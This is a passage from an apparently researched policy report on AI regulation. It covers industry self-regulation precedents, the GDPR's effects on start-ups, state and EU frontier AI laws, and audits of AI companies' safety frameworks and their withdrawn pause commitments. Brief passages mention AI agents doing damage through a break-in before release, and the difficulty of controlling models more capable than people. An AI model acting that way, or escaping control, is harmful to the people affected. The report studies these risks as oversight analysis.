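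Laboratories that broke the NIH guidelines could lose their federal grants, so most academic biologists had little choice but to comply. Private companies could ignore the guidelines but generally followed them. As evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe, the NIH relaxed the rules, and biotechnology grew into a large industry. The episode is a good counterexample to Andreessen's worry that restrictions only ever expand. Critics point out that the scientists left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, but the scientists did voluntarily pause promising research, and the pause did little lasting harm.

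### The early internet

The internet of the 1990s is the best counterexample to this caution. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead. Engineers agreed on technical standards in voluntary groups. Amazon, Google and Wikipedia started without asking a regulator's permission. Andreessen saw this firsthand because he helped write the first popular web browser. Defenders of light regulation infer that AI would benefit from the same freedom.

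They can also point to an early internet accident that was handled well. In November 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The government prosecuted the student under an existing law and paid for a centre to coordinate defence, but did not start licensing programmers. Andreessen recommends roughly the same approach for AI.

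But the technical standards succeeded because a company that ignores the common standard for sending data cannot connect to anyone. Safety rules lack this incentive, since a company that skips a safety test saves money.

Critics give more weight to the record on online privacy, where self-regulation had to restrain companies. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which had encouraged websites to protect privacy voluntarily, found that only 20% of sites collecting personal information followed four basic privacy principles even in part. It asked Congress for a law, but Congress did not pass one. Many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier. As in the chemical industry, the least trustworthy companies had the most to gain from joining, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

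The internet's success is a strong argument for leaving most uses of AI alone. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of damage Amodei fears from a swarm of agents, because nobody could have done such damage with the internet of 1995.

### How frontier AI compares

According to Andrew King in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes share outside pressure, impartial evaluation, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Rees's account of INPO adds another condition, which is that the industry has only a few companies and they share a reputation. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

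The frontier AI industry has few companies. Even including the leading Chinese laboratories, there are fewer than the 26 utilities that ran American nuclear reactors in 2010. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. This is harder to do unnoticed in a small group. However, the utilities barely competed with each other, so one lost no competitive advantage by lending its best engineers to a struggling neighbour. An AI company that did so could give away secrets worth billions of dollars. American companies would also worry that an agreement to slow down would break competition law.

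AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe, and AI may be becoming one of them. The Hugging Face break-in made OpenAI more cautious, but it did far less damage to AI than Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. INPO, Responsible Care and SUBSAFE all followed disasters, so the worry is that AI companies' fortunes will depend on each other's safety only after a disaster of their own. The scientists at Asilomar acted before a disaster, but they were not giving up a market worth billions.

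A shared reputation can also encourage the wrong kind of cooperation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. A fishing community cannot protect its fish stocks this way, because persuading the public that there are plenty of fish does not increase the catch.

Frontier AI probably compares worst with these industries on measurement. Researchers could detect Responsible Care's failings because the law required companies to report their emissions of each chemical. INPO can count emergency shutdowns. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI, because a model's rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the test. INPO also lacked good measures at first and took a few years to work out what its inspectors should look at. But reactors used a few known designs that changed slowly, whereas a method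 for inspecting AI models could be out of date within a year.

The legal threat is also weak. The White House's block on two Claude models showed that the government can act, but no American regulator can yet inspect a frontier laboratory at any time and stop its work for failing a safety standard. If an INPO for AI found a laboratory with failings like those at Peach Bottom, it could not turn to a regulator with those powers.

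Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that promised to police themselves actually did. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Perhaps a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, this suggests that governments would get more from routine inspection of every frontier company than from demanding promises after each scandal, and that they should rely least on the promises of the most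 careless company.

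## Measured effects of regulation on innovation and competition

Self-regulation worked best in industries where a public authority backed it, but public authority also has drawbacks. Accelerationists argue that regulation slows useful technology and protects large companies from new competitors. The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from older rules, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

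### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them and restricts how companies can use that data, for example to target advertising. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a third fewer a year later. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%. The paper attributes both declines to the GDPR.

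The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. Developers apparently cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that prevents half of new apps also prevents about half of the successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, without counting the value of better privacy.

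Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The number of apps there fell by 116,654 in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was equally subject to the law, lost hardly any apps that spring. The GDPR was therefore probably responsible for much less than the full decline in existing apps.

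The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large on Apple's store. However, the GDPR covers any app with European users, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and a market that was filling up might show a similar fall. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but it is good evidence that the GDPR prevented some useful products, though perhaps not half of them.

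Research on investment has a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in Europe with deals elsewhere before and after the law. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30% for those less than three years old. An American investment boom could have produced the same gap, but a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

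The data ended less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six months. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to the end of 2019. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but that could have been due to chance. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. This suggests that part of the problem was uncertainty about the law's requirements, which local investors could judge better.

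The GDPR also helped the largest companies, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for their European visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

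The accelerationists are therefore right that a well-meant law can deter start-ups and favour incumbents. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, and to products more than to research. In AI, the nearest equivalent of an app developer is a small company building a product on somebody else's model. The GDPR's effects are thus a warning mainly about regulating applications, which is the kind of regulation LeCun prefers. A law that covered only the few companies training frontier models would not apply to most of these small companies' products.

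### French companies with 49 employees

Exempting small companies from a law gives them a reason to stay small. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to study how regulation affects invention.

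France has an unusually large number of companies just below 50 employees, and the share of them that innovate drops sharply at that size. This could have some other cause, so economists also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. They seem to have passed up growth to avoid the rules that apply at 50 employees.

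Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and leave France about 5% poorer after fifty years than it would otherwise be. The estimate leaves out whatever French workers gain from the rules.

Incremental patents fell, but radical ones did not. A company that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for an invention that takes it well past 50 employees. But other economists comparing countries have found that strict employment law reduces radical inventions and not incremental ones, so it would be unwise to conclude that regulation never prevents breakthroughs.

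A revenue threshold would probably distort AI companies' behaviour less than a threshold based on the computing used in training. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year and begins at $500 million in revenue. A company earning $490 million would not give up much growth to save 2% of its revenue. A computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a company could stop a training run just short of it and lose very little.

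### When regulation encourages invention

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to invent things they would otherwise have missed. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* distinguishes three versions of this idea. The weak version is that regulation stimulates innovation, and the strong version is that it makes companies more productive overall. The narrow version is that policies that work through prices, such as a pollution tax, are more likely to produce gains than policies that prescribe a method.

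The European carbon market, which began in 2005, is a good test of the weak version. Power stations and factories above a certain size need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule can therefore cover a company that runs a few large plants but not a similar company that runs many small ones. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared such companies before and after the market began.

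Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by an estimated 36% among the 3,428 regulated companies that had a good match among unregulated companies, or about 9% across all 5,500 regulated companies. The regulated companies did not cut back on other inventions. But they hold so few of Europe's low-carbon patents that the total rose by less than 1%.

Evidence for the strong version is weaker. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some estimates were positive and others negative, but the most common result was no statistically significant effect. These results support neither the claim that regulation will pay for itself nor the assumption that it always makes an industry less competitive.

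An OECD analysis found that stricter environmental policy raised productivity at the most productive fifth of companies and lowered it at the least productive half. Some of the least productive companies seem to have closed. This fits the accelerationists' claim that the strongest companies cope best with regulation, although the less productive companies weren't necessarily new or small.

This work suggests that a good AI rule could redirect research towards safety. If developers had to pay more when their models were harder to control, they would have a reason to invent better ways to inspect and contain them. The OECD found that price-based policies harmed productivity less than other policies did. An insurance premium that rises with the danger is more like a carbon price than a fixed list of tests is, because it lets developers choose the cheapest way to become safer. However, the danger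 is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide.

### Little Tech and the fixed-cost objection

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) applies the worry about incumbents to technology start-ups in general, which it calls Little Tech. It argues that start-ups are at the forefront of American technology but begin with almost every disadvantage, including less money and fewer customers than established companies, and that incumbents then seek regulation that new companies cannot afford to follow. Andreessen and Horowitz say this has produced "government-enforced monopolies and cartels" in market after market, and they consider bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Andreessen's earlier argument about Baptists and bootleggers made a similar point about the bootleggers, who support regulation because they profit from it.

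Effective accelerationists see signs of stagnation caused by regulation across the American economy, including slow productivity growth. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether regulation explained the long decline in the rate at which Americans start companies and create jobs. They used the text of federal regulations to measure how much regulation applied to each industry, and concluded that its growth could not explain the decline. Tabarrok is a well-known critic of excessive regulation, so he had no obvious motive to reach this conclusion. But the text of regulations is a crude measure of their burden, because one very damaging rule could matter more than many trivial ones.

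David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a more specific objection after Amodei proposed a federal law in November 2026. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a laboratory has only one family of models to assess. He said the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

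A law that imposed the same compliance cost on every developer would favor the largest companies. If the cost were $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, 2% at a company that earns $500 million, and twice the entire revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million.

The burden of American regulation is heaviest for medium-sized companies. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, measures that burden as the share of a company's wage bill spent on compliance work. The share was highest at companies with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest companies and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, 18% higher than at large ones. Fixed costs help explain why large companies have an advantage over medium-sized ones, while exemptions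 and lighter enforcement may protect the smallest.

If AI follows this pattern, the companies most at risk from a regulatory threshold are medium-sized laboratories that have just become large enough for the rules to apply, rather than small start-ups. This would harm competition, because these laboratories are trying to catch up with companies a hundred times their size and may be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

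### Whom the AI laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three use tests of both computing power and revenue. The European Union uses computing power alone.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
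| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same group | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same group | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

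California's law covers catastrophes, which the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Companies still write their own safety frameworks, but the law requires them to publish them. Illinois goes further by requiring an outsider to check whether the company complies, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from disclosure to verification. The chemical industry's record with outside auditing suggests that it matters what the auditors examine.

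The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes nearly everyone. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that adapts a small model to answer customers' questions uses far less computing.

The revenue threshold exempts start-ups that could afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. LeCun's AMI Labs, with its $1 billion, could train one and still avoid the Illinois audit as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million. Smaller developers above the computing threshold do have a few duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents in Illinois.

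California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Incumbents designing a law to keep competitors out would probably not have included this provision.

The fixed-cost objection is stronger in Europe. A model at the EU's threshold needs a tenth as much computing, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions, and a developer with no revenue has the same basic duties as Google. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models must also document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from some of this paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

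### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates are for the European Commission's original 2021 proposal to regulate high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Commission estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system might have to spend as much as €330,000 to set one up.

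The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, used figures from that study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It warned that a small company with a high-risk product could have to pay up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led the supporting study, replied that the €31 billion estimate was based on classing far too many AI systems as high-risk and assuming that companies had no existing quality system.

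Even if the total estimate was too high, a bill of €400,000 could put a start-up with a medical product out of business, while a large manufacturer probably already has a quality system in place. Again, the danger to small companies comes from rules on applications.

There are few firm estimates of the cost of complying with the state frontier laws. Twenty specialists at $400,000 each and a $2 million annual audit would cost $10 million a year, and a more demanding audit could cost several times that. Even $50 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold, but 0.1% for one that earned $50 billion. The smaller company would have a legitimate complaint, which a legislature could address by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

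New York and Illinois largely followed California's frontier AI law, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance paperwork instead of preparing it three times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together have created a national standard in practice.

### Whether the exemptions will last

Start-ups cannot be sure that the thresholds will stay where they are. In 1972 Congress lowered the threshold for the federal ban on job discrimination from 25 employees to 15. In 2018 it raised the size at which banks automatically face the Dodd-Frank Act's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $210 billion in assets, when it collapsed five years later.

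Changes to AI thresholds have so far favoured start-ups. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, and later replaced that threshold with the revenue test. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's computing threshold without a new law.

A computing threshold also becomes stricter if nobody changes it. If the price of computing halves every two years, a $140 million training run will cost $35 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. A legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising the threshold.

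There is a reasonable case for lowering the revenue threshold instead. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. If a small model can help somebody attack a power grid, its developer's modest revenue does not reduce the harm. Exempting start-ups protects competition, but it also leaves any danger from their models to self-regulation.

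Rules on large developers can also affect their customers. Airia, which sells software for managing AI, expects the duties in Illinois to spread through contracts and procurement. It would profit if customers believed this, but something similar happened under the GDPR. Start-ups that relied on large platforms had to wait for them to decide how to comply, and some platforms later changed their approach. An AI developer might likewise protect itself by requiring every business using its model to keep records or report incidents.

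The thresholds may not exclude Sacks's small custom models. A bank with billions in revenue easily exceeds the revenue threshold. If it downloads a very large open-weight model and trains it further on its own documents, it does little computing itself, but California's definition adds that computing to the amount used in the original training run. It is therefore unclear whether the bank has "trained" a frontier model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. American legislatures could adopt a similar rule, which would answer much of Sacks's objection without exempting the companies that build the largest models.

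## Audits of AI companies' voluntary promises

Frontier AI companies published safety policies and made other safety promises before any American law required them to. Several groups of researchers have checked how well the companies kept these promises. The largest companies have kept many of them, particularly the less demanding ones, but have weakened the most important one, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

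### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to look for dangers in their models before release, with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models against theft and reward people who reported flaws. The other commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

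Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety methods and gives its members a way to warn each other about threats. Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, it does not inspect its members.

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Twenty companies eventually signed them, starting at an international summit in May 2024. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep this promise by raising them.

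### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons show the four steps:

1. **Threshold.** The company names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to somebody with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
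2. **Test.** Staff check whether a new model has the ability. They often use a version that does not refuse requests, since refusals could hide what it knows. The most convincing test is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI.
3. **Safeguard.** If the model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds protections. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones, along with stronger security against theft of the weights.
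4. **Decision.** Somebody decides whether the protections are good enough and what to do if they are not.

Most frameworks are vague about at least one of these steps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

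These scores are very low partly because the test was so demanding. SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, had adapted it for AI from methods that other industries developed over decades. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore score far higher by making promises that competitors have already made.

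Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks tend to use words like "severe", which nobody can measure. A measurable limit might be a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

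Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written frameworks, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its framework. But a vague framework makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken a promise.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

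The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored 13%. Every company had reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence. Publishing security details could help a thief, so companies have a good reason to withhold them. Some of the 16 companies also train few models of their own, so they have less for a thief to steal. Still, a few described their security in general terms without obviously compromising it.

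Other scores were too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies choose whether to join, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care, and the Forum's members include the richest companies in the industry, so the difference may not be because the Forum makes its members behave better. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the promises.

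### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published one by November 2025, nine months after the deadline.

The promise seems to have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, and more than half of them had announced theirs in 2025, the year of the deadline. A promise to publish a specific document by a set date probably works better than a promise to "empower" a safety team.

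The newest check is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies, of which seven had signed the commitments and five had published a framework. The last two columns give the grades that the index's reviewers awarded for safety frameworks and overall:

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
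|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot read. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give one to the EU's AI Office.

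Publishing a framework does not necessarily restrict a company much. Elon Musk's xAI kept its promise to publish one, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. Without one, xAI could find that a model had crossed a threshold and release it anyway without breaking its own rules.

### A report card from an advocacy group

The index also covers much more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from safety test results to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The best grade in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people, was a D+.

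Some of the institute's specific findings are more informative than its grades. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. OpenAI told the institute it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California's law now requires the company to report some of these incidents, so a legal duty filled a gap in its voluntary policy.

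OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of "broad internal use" of the model. The timing matters because agents can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use, and reviewers criticised it for what it disclosed. Its rivals might do the same or worse, so an audit that relies on disclosure can penalise a company for being candid.

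There are good reasons to be wary of the grades. The institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's fears. One of them, David Krueger, wants an indefinite moratorium. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore look worse for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its survey.

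Those are only two of the 37 indicators, but each reviewer could give them as much weight as they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one or two severe reviewers lowered the averages. It also admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. The evidence it publishes for each indicator is more useful than the letter grades, because readers who disagree with the panel can use it to reach their own conclusions.

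Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said that companies using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" is also a danger. LeCun would agree, and the index probably does undervalue the scrutiny that open models allow, because it is designed around companies that run their own models. But this does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta published one in 2025 while it was still releasing open-weight models.

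Other companies have become more willing to cooperate. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered the survey. Five of nine did so in 2026, when Meta answered and xAI did not. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies and that taking part "shows that they care". Companies might also take part because they care about their grades, which could be enough to improve some policies.

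### Is the industry becoming more secretive?

All these audits depend on what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators, including what data a company trained its model on, how it tested the model and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

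Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for information on six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting.

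Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025. Companies usually published safety test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the test questions, its answers are little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

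IBM scored 95, so a company can be open and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

OpenAI came first in the study of the White House promises but did poorly in the transparency index, where it fell from second to fifth among the six companies scored every year. The two results are compatible because the White House had not asked companies to disclose their training data, so a company can do what it promised and still keep most of its work secret.

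The audits are also not fully independent of one another. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the Future of Life Institute based its framework indicators on SaferAI's. If SaferAI's criteria are too strict, both organizations' assessments of safety frameworks will be too harsh.

### What happened to the promise to stop

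The most demanding promises have become weaker as competition has grown. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce any adjustment publicly, and would not adjust its safeguards if doing so meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

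This argument has some merit for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent, a criminal can use that one, so OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because if one company has a model it cannot control, a second one adds to the danger.

Other companies besides OpenAI have weakened their promises. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitment to pause and that Meta had weakened its own.

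Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because its original promise had gone furthest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

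For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that the industry do much more than Anthropic itself plans to do. It recommends that any company with a model able to automate AI research make a strong case that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still fail to make that case.

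Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

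It also found that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and thought that some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded in a report that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

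Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would be unable to do research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, added in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

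Karnofsky is right, but that was also the policy's weakness. The promise mattered only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when a company would most want to revise it. Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing, so it withdrew the promise to pause without having broken it. One of the institute's reviewers thought the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

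Anthropic could easily have kept the old promise and quietly defined the next safeguards so that they required very little. It says it considered this and rejected it. It also posts old versions of the policy online, most with a marked-up copy showing the changes, which makes its retreat easier to trace than a rival's might be.

Conditional promises could still work if companies can see each other slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply when it is confident that the other relevant developers are also following its recommendations. But if the condition covers every serious competitor, the most careless one can keep the promise from taking effect. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F, so the other companies have an excuse to relax whenever one of these three catches up.

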